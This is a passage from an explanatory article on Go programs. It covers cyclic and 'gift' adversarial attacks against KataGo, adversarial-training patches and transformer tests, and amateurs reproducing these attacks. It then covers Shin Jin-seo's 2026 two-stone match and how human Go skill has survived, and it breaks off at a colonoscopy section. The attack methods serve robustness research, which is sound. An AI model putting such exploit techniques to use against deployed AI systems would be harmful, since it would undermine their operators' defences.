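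Wu's wording describes the evidence best. Professionals who play normally have almost no chance against the top Go programs, so it would be misleading to say that none are superhuman. But "superhuman" without a qualification suggests that a person can't expect to win, and Pelrine could expect to beat the programs he played. The best human players could presumably learn the strategy too, and would probably carry it out better than he did.

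Human players have weaknesses too, so a program might be superhuman even in the worst case if the best people were just as easy to exploit. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* therefore proposes testing whether an opponent can make the program commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. KataGo fails this test because even a player with a few months' experience might have saved some of the rings it lost.

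Nobody can play a million training games against a frozen copy of a professional, so people's weaknesses can't be measured in the same way. The LessWrong author doubts that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit like this. A professional could also learn from the first defeat, whereas JBXKata005 didn't learn between games, and Pelrine captured a ring in all 15 games.

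## Why does the weakness exist, and can it be removed?

Go programs probably misjudge rings of stones mainly because rings are rare in the games they learn from, and nobody has found a way to remove the weakness completely. KataGo's developer, David Wu, trained it on positions from the cyclic attack, and the original attacker stopped winning. Researchers then trained new attackers that beat improved versions of KataGo, the latest of which was a network from May 2024. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of later networks.

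### Why do programs misjudge rings?

Wu gave his explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post about attempts to defend KataGo. He wrote that self-play explores ordinary fights reasonably well but rarely produces cyclic groups, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. Ring fights also come in a huge number of forms. The ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The stones inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and every group involved may have a different number of liberties.

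In a Go Magic interview published in March 2026, Wu described a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups and fails on rings. To tell a real eye from a false one, players look at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds at least two of them, the eye is usually false, because the stones around it aren't properly connected and the opponent can force the owner to fill it in. But a ring can live with two eyes that both look false, a shape players call a two-headed dragon. Each part of the ring touches both eyes, so it always has two liberties that the opponent can't fill. People sometimes get this wrong too, but usually understand it soon after somebody explains it.

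KataGo's network may have learned similar shortcuts. It was a convolutional network until recently, so most of its layers combine information about each point with information about nearby points. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports Wu's suggestion that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that the method fails on larger groups. For example, if the network counted a group's liberties by carrying a running total from stone to stone, the total would be right for a line of stones. In a ring, the count could go all the way around and include the same liberties twice, so the ring would look safer than it is. Nobody has shown that KataGo counts this way, and Wu also gave it components that summarise the whole board in a single layer.

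Tseng and colleagues found better evidence that the ring shape itself causes the mistake. They built a position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning, but one of their programs, with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning on average. When they broke the ring by swapping one stone, the estimate for White fell to 1.7 percent. With 2,048 visits, the program also evaluated the original position correctly, giving White a 6.5 percent chance.

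Search is supposed to correct such mistakes, but it relies on the same network, which usually keeps predicting a win with high confidence until just before the capture. Suppose the capture is eight moves away and the search gives the right move a fifth of its visits at each step. Only 0.2⁸ of the visits, or about one in 390,000, follow the whole line. A search with 4,096 visits almost certainly misses it, and one with 10 million reaches it about 26 times. Real searches shift their visits as results come in, but the example shows why extra search helps slowly.

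### Training KataGo on the attack

Wu began adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. KataGo kept learning from self-play, but 0.08 percent of its games now started from positions he had written by hand, based on the original attack. He added more as Go players found other rings that KataGo misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. This is a kind of adversarial training, which means training a program further on the attacks or positions that defeated it.

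It worked against the original attacker, which had won 97 percent of its games against the 2022 network and won none against the defended one. But a fixed attacker is an easy test, because a real opponent can adapt. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their attacker further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 47 percent of its games. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks. All three attackers won by capturing rings:

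| KataGo network | Attacker's wins, 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins, 65,536 visits | Extra training for the attacker | KataGo's total training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | – | 1,155 | 25,888 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 1,098 | 33,482 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 293 | 41,511 |

The visits listed are KataGo's, and the attackers always had 600. The last two columns are in V100 processor-days. "Extra" training excludes the training of the earlier attacker that each new one started from. With that included, the attacker that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 processor-days to train, or 9 percent of KataGo's total.

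In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' attacks to KataGo's training. The cyclic attacker that had won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 network won only 3 percent against the May 2024 network. The researchers then trained a new attacker in only 293 processor-days, and it won 75 percent of its games. The new attacker builds a bigger, oblong ring, a change that would hardly matter to a human defender.

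Nearly all of KataGo's training was meant to improve its ordinary play, so the total is a poor measure of how much computing the defence took. KataGo trained for about 18,400 processor-days between the last network without cyclic positions and the May 2024 network. If 0.3 percent of that went into games from the added positions, the defence took about 55 processor-days, less than a fifth of the extra training for the attack that beat it. This excludes the work of finding the positions, some of which Wu got from other people's attacks.

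### The gift attack

One of the attacks that Wu trained against in February 2024 did not involve rings. Hoping to find something new, Tseng and colleagues had started training from an early version of the original attacker, which hadn't yet learned to capture rings. The resulting attacker won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits. Its training took about 1,860 processor-days in total, or 6 percent as much as KataGo's.

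The gift attack is named for the two stones that KataGo needlessly gives the attacker. KataGo plays a move that lets the attacker capture them, and could then capture one stone in return if the superko rule didn't forbid repeating an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker has arranged the board so that it can use the delay to bring a dead group back to life.

Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change with the superko rule. The rule hardly ever matters, and in ordinary games the same shape is often harmless, so the network had probably learned to ignore the rule. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so search corrects it much more easily than the mistake about rings. The attack became far less effective once KataGo had more than about 1,000 visits.

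The May 2024 network won all 200 test games against the gift attacker. Tseng and colleagues don't report training a new gift attack against that network, so it may still have a related weakness. But the gift flaw has far fewer variations than ring fights do, so it should be easier to fix with more examples.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had added positions by hand, so Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process. They started with KataGo's 2022 network and the original attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. About 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, a much larger share than Wu had devoted to attacks, and the rest were self-play.

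KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against each attacker with 256 visits, and the later versions also beat the attackers from earlier rounds, though they still lost occasionally. The final version was about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, but still clearly superhuman.

The researchers tested it with the attacker from the ninth round, which it had not trained against, and with two attackers trained separately:

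| Attacker | Where its training started | Extra processor-days | Wins, 512 visits | Wins, 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round attacker | eighth-round attacker | 1,005 | – | 59% |
| "Atari" attacker | early version of the original | 1,237 | 81% | 4% |
| "Stalling" attacker | original cyclic attacker | 211 | 91% | 5% |

The ninth-round attacker still won 42 percent of its games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Its training over all nine rounds, including the original attacker's, took 7,337 processor-days, 26 percent of the total for the final KataGo. KataGo's total includes the eight earlier attackers because KataGo needed them for its training.

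All three attackers capture rings. The atari attacker is named for the many stones it leaves in atari, meaning in groups with only one liberty left. It leads KataGo to build a ring out of bamboo joints, each made of two parallel pairs of stones with a gap one point wide between them. A joint is normally a safe connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play on the other. Finally, the attacker threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it and loses the whole ring on the next move, when it could have captured some of the attacker's stones instead.

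An outsider attacking the final defended version of KataGo wouldn't have the ninth-round attacker or the eight before it. The atari and stalling attackers are closer to what an outsider could train, and both nearly always lost when KataGo had 4,096 visits. But the ninth-round attacker shows that the final version still had a serious weakness, which someone else might find with more training. Progress can also be sudden, as it was when the original attacker learned to beat KataGo with a lot of search.

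The ninth-round attacker also won 36 percent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against it. So Wu's hand-written positions and the automated rounds left some of the same gaps, even though they exposed KataGo to different attacks.

### A different kind of network

If convolution causes the problem, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly should do better. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a network developed for images. It divides the board into small squares, and every layer can combine information from any of them. They trained it with KataGo's self-play method, using only its own games.

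Training took 563 processor-days, adjusted for some inefficient settings. The researchers estimate that the program was about as strong as a top human at 32,768 visits and slightly superhuman at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. Ryan Li, a 4-dan, beat it with a notoriously difficult corner sequence, then lost a second game in which he had agreed not to use that sequence.

The original attacker won 2.5 percent of its games against the new program at 512 visits, even though it had never trained against a transformer. After another 409 processor-days of training, it won 78 percent when the transformer had 65,536 visits. The extra training took nearly three quarters as much computation as training the transformer. That share is much higher than in the attacks on KataGo, mainly because the transformer had so little training. The retrained attacker also beat a convolutional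 program trained for comparison.

So convolution can't be the only cause. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website, all the programs known to be vulnerable before this test used convolutional networks, which had made convolution a plausible cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. The transformer became vulnerable early in its training and stayed vulnerable as it got stronger. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

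A later experiment suggests that the type of network still makes some difference. Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games by strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated between convolutional and transformer layers. They tested both on 24 recorded games by Wang and colleagues' attacker. By their measure, the attack had a 70 percent chance of succeeding against the convolutional network and a 24 percent chance against the mixed one.

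Neither network had learned from self-play, so a program can develop the weakness without it. Large rings are also rare in human games, so a lack of examples explains the weakness better than self-play alone. The mixed network did better with the same examples, so its design probably helped it learn more from them. But recorded games can't show how it would do against an attacker trained to beat it, and Wu's first defence also looked very good until somebody trained a new attacker.

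### Can people carry out the new attacks?

Kellin Pelrine studied the new attackers' games and then tried their methods without a computer's help. These are his results as Tseng and colleagues report them:

| Attack | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | December 2023 KataGo | won at 1 visit, failed several times at 256 and 512 |
| Cyclic, as used against December 2023 KataGo | December 2023 KataGo, 512 visits | won after more than 20 attempts |
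| Cyclic with a bigger ring | December 2023 KataGo, 4,096 visits | won on the third attempt |
| Cyclic | vision transformer, 65,536 visits | won, the easiest of the four |

The gift attack is hard for a person to carry out because KataGo must search enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to detect the disaster that follows. To use it, Pelrine would have to balance the value of moves all over the board very precisely. For the bigger ring, he mainly had to keep the inner group from growing too large and give the surrounding stones plenty of liberties.

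Wu's training made the attack harder, but not impossible, for Pelrine, who had beaten an undefended bot in 14 of 15 games. The number of attempts he needed also depended heavily on which attack he copied. Against the December 2023 network, he needed more than 20 attempts to win with one attack but only three with another, even though the network had eight times as many visits in the second case. A player who keeps failing with one kind of ring may only need to try a different one.

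### Where do things stand in 2026?

In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He also called the underlying problem unsolved, because there will always be some combination of ring, liberties and eyes that the added examples don't cover. The interview may have taken place well before its publication in March 2026, since the interviewer describes the original research, from 2022 and 2023, as "a year or two ago".

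KataGo has changed a lot since the last published attack. In May 2024 it moved to a larger network, which Tseng and colleagues didn't test. By spring 2026, the newest network in the main run had trained on about 5.8 billion examples, according to KataGo's training site. Counting only examples added since December 2022, when Wu started including cyclic positions, it had trained on about 2.2 times as many as the May 2024 network. If he kept adding cyclic positions at a similar rate, the newest network has trained on many more of them.

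KataGo has since released transformer networks too. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a website that analyses players' games, reports much stronger analysis and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Those fights could include ones involving rings, but the notice doesn't mention them. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable, but it was far weaker than KataGo and had no training on cyclic positions, so its results are weak evidence of how the new networks would do.

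The training site's list of updates, which runs to March 2026, has nothing about rings either. But it also leaves out the positions that Wu added in December 2022 and February 2024, so he could have improved the defence again without announcing it there. The newest networks are probably harder to beat with a ring than the May 2024 one, but someone would have to train a new attacker to find out how much harder.

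### Can KataGo's developers patch every hole?

One view is that each patch removes some of the weak positions, so attacks will eventually become impractical, and another is that a patch only makes the attacker switch to a slightly different ring. For cyclic attacks, the results up to 2024 fit the second view better, because each new attacker found a ring that worked, and the last one needed the least extra training. Patches may eventually make the gift attack impractical, since it has fewer variations.

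Some evidence suggests that patching helps even against rings. The attacker that beat the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside its ring every time, while the original attacker's shapes had varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left the attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit. They also found that defending against a known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 processor-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

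That ratio overstates the defender's advantage, because the defender has to find the attacks before training against them. In the nine-round experiment, the researchers trained both sides. An outside attacker needs only one method that works, and once somebody has found it, other people can copy it without repeating the search.

To decide between the two views, researchers would need to measure how much compute it takes to train a new attacker after each patch. They would have to keep everything else the same, including the attacker's starting point, KataGo's visits and the win rate the attacker has to reach, such as 50 percent against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Patching would be working if the compute needed for an attack kept rising much faster than the compute needed for a patch, but if it stayed level, the patches would only be moving the flaw.

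The published training figures aren't enough to settle this. The extra training needed to attack KataGo fell from 1,155 processor-days to 293, but the researchers had also improved their training settings, and the last two attackers started from one that already beat a defended KataGo. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers' training varied between 238 and 1,195 processor-days with no clear trend. The researchers stopped some rounds when the attacker was winning and others when it had used up its allotted computation, so the figures don't all measure how much training an attacker needed to win.

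There is also a limit to how much computation an attack can require. Somebody who used as much computation as KataGo's own training took could train an equally strong program and win half the games by playing ordinary Go. For the May 2024 network, that would be about 41,500 processor-days, or 142 times the extra training that the last attack needed. If every patch doubled the computation needed for a new attack, it would take a little over seven patches to reach that limit.

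Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways to avoid patching one attack at a time. A program could train against many different opponents instead of only copies of itself, which might lead it to discover rings on its own. It could also keep learning while people play against it, so that an attacker would no longer have a fixed target.

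## How far behind the machines are the best human players in 2026?

The best human player seems to be about two handicap stones behind KataGo, provided he has hours to think and KataGo isn't set up to exploit a weaker opponent. This rough figure comes mainly from a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026, in which Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, received two stones from KataGo in each game. He lost the first game and won the other two. Other professionals would probably need more stones, and Shin thinks that nobody can beat the best programs on even terms.

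### The terms of the match

Besides giving Shin two stones, KataGo took only half a point of komi, the compensation for moving second, instead of the usual 7.5 or so, according to Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*. Shin therefore began with a lead of about 18.5 points and a win rate of 99 percent, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean news agency Yonhap.

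That 99 percent applies to games between equally strong players, so it greatly overstates a human's chances. FineArt, Tencent's program, regularly gives professionals two stones in casual online games, and Morse estimates that it wins about 90 percent of them.

Shin had five hours per game, plus 30-second overtime. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and the organisers stopped it from calculating while Shin was thinking, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports. The second game lasted 290 moves and about 4 hours 50 minutes. KataGo's 145 moves took at most 48 minutes, so Shin spent about four hours on his, or roughly 100 seconds per move. If KataGo had been free to calculate during Shin's turns, it would have had up to six times as long. Go Magic's course *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the handicap stones and the extra time together were meant to give the two sides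 roughly equal chances.

KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a powerful home set-up. Press reports don't give the network version or the number of visits. A good home computer takes more than an hour to run ten million visits, so it could run at most about 55,000 in 20 seconds. Four cards should be faster, although KataGo's newer networks may need more time per visit. The time limit made KataGo weaker, but even a tenth of 55,000 visits would be far more than the 128 or so it needs to be superhuman.

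### How Shin lost once and won twice

| Game | Date | Moves | Result | Points KataGo recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned | more than 18.5 |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

Almost immediately in the first game, KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance. According to Morse's account of Shin's interview afterwards, Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He played too defensively, then felt he had to make up for it and started a fight in the centre. His win rate began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead.

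In the second game, Shin deliberately steered KataGo into the "flying knife", the longest and most famous of the standard corner sequences. It is so complicated that people who have studied it for years still make mistakes, but Shin knew the right moves, which Morse says he had memorised from KataGo itself. KataGo therefore gained almost nothing during the sequence, which lasted until move 53, and Shin's win rate was still 99 percent at the end of it. The sequence also filled nearly a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

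A strong human giving a two-stone handicap would probably have avoided a sequence that the opponent was likely to have memorised. KataGo normally looks for the best move against an opponent as good as itself, who would find the right replies whether or not they had memorised them.

KataGo then attacked repeatedly. Shin dealt with each attack, but his lead was down to 6 points by move 160, when he cut off a large white group in the centre. The cut raised his lead to 8 points but made the position riskier, and his win rate later fell as low as 89 percent. Shin told reporters that at one point he thought he would lose. He found the right reply to KataGo's counterattack, then kept his lead through the endgame.

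The third game had no big fight. According to 观察者网, Shin had said beforehand that he would avoid fighting and secure territory. At move 80 he began an attack that gave him a strong position from the top of the board to the centre, which he turned into territory. He kept recounting the score and playing safe moves until the end.

### Why did calm play work?

Go players disagree about where KataGo's advantage lies. 羊城晚报 describes the usual view that people should avoid fighting it. When a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, the human assumes it has already worked out what will happen, and this affects their nerves and their choice of moves.

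Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games and that KataGo's advantage is judgment. Shin could work out two very different continuations, one winning by 9 points and the other by 7, without being able to tell which was better. The second game gives his view some support, since KataGo had recovered about 12 points before the fight in the centre became critical. But KataGo was attacking for much of that time, so better calculation could also explain those points.

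Calm play makes sense on either view. A player with an 18-point lead can give up a point or two many times and still win, but may lose the game by misjudging one fight.

Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* draws a different lesson, that Shin won by abandoning what he had learned from KataGo and playing like a human. Shin encouraged this reading by saying after the match that building the board in his own style mattered more than imitating AI. But he won the second game partly through 53 moves that ended in a sequence he had studied with KataGo, and his originality was in choosing when to use it.

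Shin almost certainly did not try the cyclic strategy, which amateurs have used to beat KataGo. No account of the match mentions a captured ring, and the strategy requires the kind of large, complicated fight that he was trying to avoid. Both of his wins were also decided by counting territory at the end, whereas a program usually resigns after a successful cyclic attack. The match is therefore evidence about ordinary Go, in which Shin needed a two-stone handicap. Kellin Pelrine, a much weaker player, used the cyclic strategy to beat a version of KataGo after giving it nine handicap stones.

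### What do the winning margins mean?

It is tempting to subtract the final margin from the starting lead and call the result the gap between Shin and KataGo:

second game: 18.5 − 4.5 = 14 points

third game: 18.5 − 11.5 = 7 points

Playing first without komi is worth about 7 points, so the third result seems to imply that Shin could play the machine nearly evenly with no other advantage. Morse makes this calculation, but calls the conclusion absurd and says he doesn't believe it.

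He is right not to, because Shin deliberately gave up points for safety, which was possible only because he was so far ahead. With a 7-point lead, he would have had to keep almost all of it, which would have meant accepting more of the fights he was avoiding. KataGo plays mainly to win, not to keep its losses small, so its final margin doesn't show how many points it could have gained either. The starting figure is also uncertain, since 羊城晚报 puts it at about 17 points, which would reduce both gaps by 1.5 points.

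Live in the Future compares the three results and concludes that the gap depends on style, shrinking from more than 18 points when Shin fought to about 7 when he didn't. That may be true, but three games are far too few to establish it, as the article acknowledges. Shin avoided fighting in both of the games he won, and their results still differed by 7 points.

### What can three games show?

Wins and losses are easier to interpret than margins, but Shin played only three games on these terms. The 95 percent confidence interval for his chance of winning such a game therefore runs from about 9 to 99 percent.

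The match does make very low values unlikely. If p is Shin's chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10 percent, like the typical professional's against FineArt, the chance of a result this good would have been 2.8 percent. With a 20 percent chance per game it would have been 10 percent, and with a 50 percent chance per game, 50 percent. So Shin probably had better chances than professionals usually have at two stones. He may well have been the favourite, but he could also have been a clear underdog who did unusually well that week.

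For a better estimate, the organisers would have to find the handicap at which Shin wins half his games. Stones are a coarse way to do this, because two stones are worth 18.5 points and the next smaller traditional handicap, playing Black without komi, is worth only about 7. The organisers could instead start the games from an empty board and give Shin extra points, adjusting the number by one or two at a time. Morse practises against KataGo this way, with 35 extra points.

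Even a precise measure of the gap would apply only to one set-up of KataGo, which has an optional mode for handicap games. Morse says the developers trained KataGo in games where one side had many more visits than the other, for example 800 against 50, so that it learned which moves work against an opponent that searches less. In this mode KataGo plays aggressive moves that a copy of itself would refute but a weaker player might not. Morse believes the organisers turned some of these features down for the match, although the odd opening in the first game had made him think the mode was on. With the mode fully on, a two-stone handicap might not have been enough for the human player.

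### Other games with handicap stones

Before the match, KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals at two stones, according to the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as cited by 观察者网. People in the Go world thought Shin would do well to win a single game. FineArt's results against professionals are similar. When professionals do beat it with two stones, they usually win by half a point or a few points, and Morse doubts that anyone has ever won by 11.5 points.

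But those games were casual, and the professionals had about a minute per move, while Shin had hours to think and could win up to 250 million won. FineArt is also a different program. In *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, a discussion on the Online-Go forum, one poster says KataGo had overtaken FineArt by May 2024. If that's right, Shin's result is more impressive, but his extra time may explain much of the difference in results.

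Lower-ranked professionals needed more stones in a test in Seoul on 14 April 2026. *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (PR Newswire, 2026), the organisers' announcement, describes a program called GreenSpot that ran on a single graphics card. Its opponents were to be ranked roughly 313th to 446th in the world. Each side would have five minutes plus overtime, and the handicap would change by one stone after every game. According to posts in *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, the professionals lost two games with five stones and won with four. A three-stone game ended in a time-out that one poster blamed on a technical problem.

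This doesn't mean that GreenSpot is two or three stones stronger than KataGo, since the professionals were much weaker than Shin and had to play quickly. The organisers also presented the test as a search for an alternative to training centred on self-play, one that takes human error into account. The poster who described the five-stone losses thought that GreenSpot relied on trick moves and that the professionals made amateur mistakes because they rarely play with a handicap. Practice at handicap Go may therefore matter as well as general strength.

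Before AlphaGo, professionals liked to guess how many handicap stones they would need against God, meaning a perfect player. A poster in *Code Name* (2026), a discussion on Life in 19x19, recalls a remark, probably by Go Seigen, that he would be unsure of the result with two stones, quite sure of winning with three, and willing to bet his life on the game with four. Shin's result against KataGo looks a lot like the two-stone part of that guess. But KataGo is not perfect, and a perfect player would presumably be harder to beat at two stones, though nobody knows by how much.

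### Was Shin the first human to beat KataGo?

Some headlines made the result sound like a reversal of AlphaGo's victories. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, on 21 July. He had already beaten it two days earlier, and Pelrine had beaten it years before without receiving any stones. *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026), in the South Korean daily 서울신문, also credits Shin in its headline as the first human to break through the "wall" of KataGo, and mentions the two stones only in the summary below.

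IT之家 more accurately reports that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo with two stones in an official game. He then became the first to win an official series with two stones. Without them he would have had little hope. Live in the Future quotes him as saying, "It is impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point." Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's 2022 network with 512 visits was about 655 Elo points above the best human, who would win about 2 games in 100 against it.

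### Have people caught up since 2016?

Shin's 2–1 is a better score than Lee Sedol got against AlphaGo in 2016 or Ke Jie in 2017, but they played even games, while he had a two-stone handicap and a different opponent. His handicap doesn't prove that people have fallen further behind, because Lee's and Ke's matches didn't show how many stones they would have needed. Ke lost one game by only half a point, but that margin doesn't measure the gap any better than Shin's margins do, because AlphaGo was built to maximize its chance of winning rather than its lead.

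Ratings don't settle whether Shin is stronger than Lee was in 2016. Live in the Future gives Shin a rating of 3,697 and Lee about 3,540 in 2016, and attributes the whole difference to AI. Taken literally, the gap of 157 Elo points means Shin would win 71 percent of his games against the Lee of 2016. But each earned his rating against the professionals of his own time, and Shin's may be higher only because he is unusually far ahead of his rivals.

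To measure improvement, top professionals would have to play the same program on the same terms every few years. This would be easy to arrange, since KataGo's old networks are public and anyone can fix the number of visits. The sponsors want a match every year, but Morse says they plan to make KataGo stronger each time, perhaps starting in 2027 by turning on its handicap mode and letting it calculate during the human's turns. If Shin then loses with two stones, the result won't show whether he has become weaker or stronger since 2026.

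## Why did human skill at Go survive?

Human skill at Go probably survived mainly because professionals still have to play without a program's help. They study with programs before and after games, but practice is still worthwhile because they have to find their own moves during play. Prize money, free programs and instant grading of every move probably help too, though there is little evidence for some of these. Where people use AI during the task itself, their unaided skill may decline, but the best-known study of this, on doctors in Poland, has serious weaknesses.

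### Tournaments without machines

An amateur who copied KataGo's moves would beat the world's best professional in almost every game. If tournaments allowed this, people could win them without being good at Go.

Some chess tournaments allow engines (chess programs). In centaur chess, players may consult an engine during the game, and in engine chess the engines play on their own. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same people's results in these tournaments and in conventional ones. They found that AI made people's traditional competitive skills obsolete. Those skills therefore keep their value only where organisers ban engines.

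A ban also has to be enforceable. In September 2020, a 13-year-old Go professional secretly used a program in a match against a top player aged 33. The match, in the round of 32 of a tournament with $175,000 in total prize money, was played online because of the pandemic. Internet forum users argued about whether the 13-year-old had received help, and in November the player confessed.

Shin and colleagues used the case to test whether the Human-AI Gap can detect cheating. They compared the player's first 50 moves in that game with the first 50 in each of the player's 51 other professional games:

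| Human-AI Gap, in percentage points | Aided game | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.02 | 2.35 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 2.13 | 4.30 |

The medians are close, so the player's typical move was only slightly better than usual. The mean fell by more than half because the player made fewer large mistakes.

The difference is statistically significant, but anyone who screens games for cheating also needs to know how often an honest game looks this good. If the gaps on different moves were independent, this player's average over 50 honest moves would vary from game to game with a standard deviation of

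4.30 / √50 ≈ 0.61

The aided game was 1.33 points better than the average of the others, or about 2.2 standard deviations. Roughly one unaided game in 70 would be at least that good, so a site that screened 10,000 unaided games would wrongly flag about 140 of them.

A careful cheat would be harder to catch. Someone who consulted a program for only three of the 50 moves, and avoided a 10-point mistake each time, would lower the average by 0.6 points. Honest players can also get very low gaps by memorising a program's moves, as Shin Jin-seo did for the opening of the second game of his 2026 match. The measure can help officials decide which games to look at, but they need other evidence before they punish anyone.

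Shin and colleagues think the player would have found it difficult to cheat in person, with many people watching. Cheating is widespread online. In 2020 the chess site Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day for using an engine. By then it had caught almost half a million cheats, including 42 grandmasters.

### Do prizes and audiences matter?

Sponsors still pay for tournaments played without computer help, which gives professionals more reason to practise. Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo had prize money, although anyone can watch two copies of a free program play better Go than he does. The sponsors evidently want something other than the best possible moves.

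This doesn't show how much the money matters to the players. Many amateurs study Go with no hope of a prize, and some professionals might keep playing for less money. To find out, researchers would need to track professionals' incomes and the numbers of students and spectators from before 2016 until now.

### A strong opponent for everyone

Strong players used to depend on each other for practice, which gave an advantage to those who knew the best players. Now any Go player can download a superhuman program for free and practice against it on a home computer. Korean players who had to do without one during military service didn't improve, while their colleagues did.

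Chess provides a bigger test, because practice machines arrived there decades earlier and reached some countries long before others. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get them until 1989. The researchers could therefore estimate

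effect = change in the West − change in the Soviet Union

This comparison removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as new chess theory.

Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 Elo points, enough to score 51.6 percent against a previously equal opponent. The effect looks small partly because it averages everyone in the region, whether or not they used a computer. If only a quarter of the players had trained with one, and nobody else had benefited, the users would have gained about 44 points each.

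Soviet and Western players followed the same trend before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989. Much else changed for Soviet players around that time, but two other results also suggest that computers caused the difference. Only players weaker than the best computer on sale benefited, and they benefited more in countries with fewer chess events per player, where human opponents were harder to find.

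A third check was less convincing. Early chess computers gave people better practice with White than with Black, so players should have improved more with White. They seemed to, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The Go results fit the same pattern. Professionals improved after superhuman programs became available, but not after the release of Crazy Stone, a weaker program.

Practising with a machine also had a drawback. Chess computers didn't make the careless mistakes that tired people make, and Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to them were worse at taking advantage of an opponent's blunders. These players also entered fewer tournaments, probably because they no longer needed them for practice. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, a summary of the research, recommends training with both machines and people.

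### Does it help to have every move graded?

A player who loses a game of Go may not know which of more than 100 moves was the worst. Programs can identify it within minutes, and professionals did not clearly improve their openings until they could get this kind of feedback.

*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) studied feedback on the chess site Lichess, where people can have a program analyse their games. In a sample of 3,000 players who had played against bots, those who analysed their losses later played more accurately against people. Analysing wins made no detectable difference. The players chose which games to analyse, so growing interest in chess may have led some of them both to study their losses and to improve.

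Feedback is only useful if the player can understand it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that engines often recommend sequences too complicated for most people to follow, especially beginners. A Go professional who sees that a move lost 12 points can usually try other moves until the reason becomes clear, but a beginner may learn only that the move was bad.

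### What did Lee Sedol lose?

Lee Sedol retired in 2019, although he could still have entered tournaments, won prizes and studied with the programs. In an interview published by a South Korean newspaper in August 2026 (연, *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다*), he said he had wanted to advance the technique of Go and inspire others by showing them a way forward. Once AI arrived, he could only try to understand and follow it, and being a professional lost its meaning for him.

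He had learned Go as an art, which to him meant it had no correct answers. Now, he said, players in effect study from an answer sheet. He laughed as he called himself perhaps the first person to lose a job to AI. He would still agree to play AlphaGo if he could go back to 2016, but he regrets preparing so little. Since retiring, he has written books, designed board games and become a professor at UNIST, a South Korean science and technology university.

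Lee lost the chance to be the one who discovers how Go should be played, although no program took his place in tournaments. Banning programs during games doesn't restore that chance, so the conditions that keep people practising protect human competition much better than they protect human discovery. Lee's retirement is only one case and doesn't show how many other players felt the same way. Players who grew up with the programs may never have expected to make such discoveries themselves.

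Players who kept playing have also lost something. For Shin Jin-seo, at least, programs have made reviewing games with other people mostly pointless.

### What happens when people use AI during the work?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

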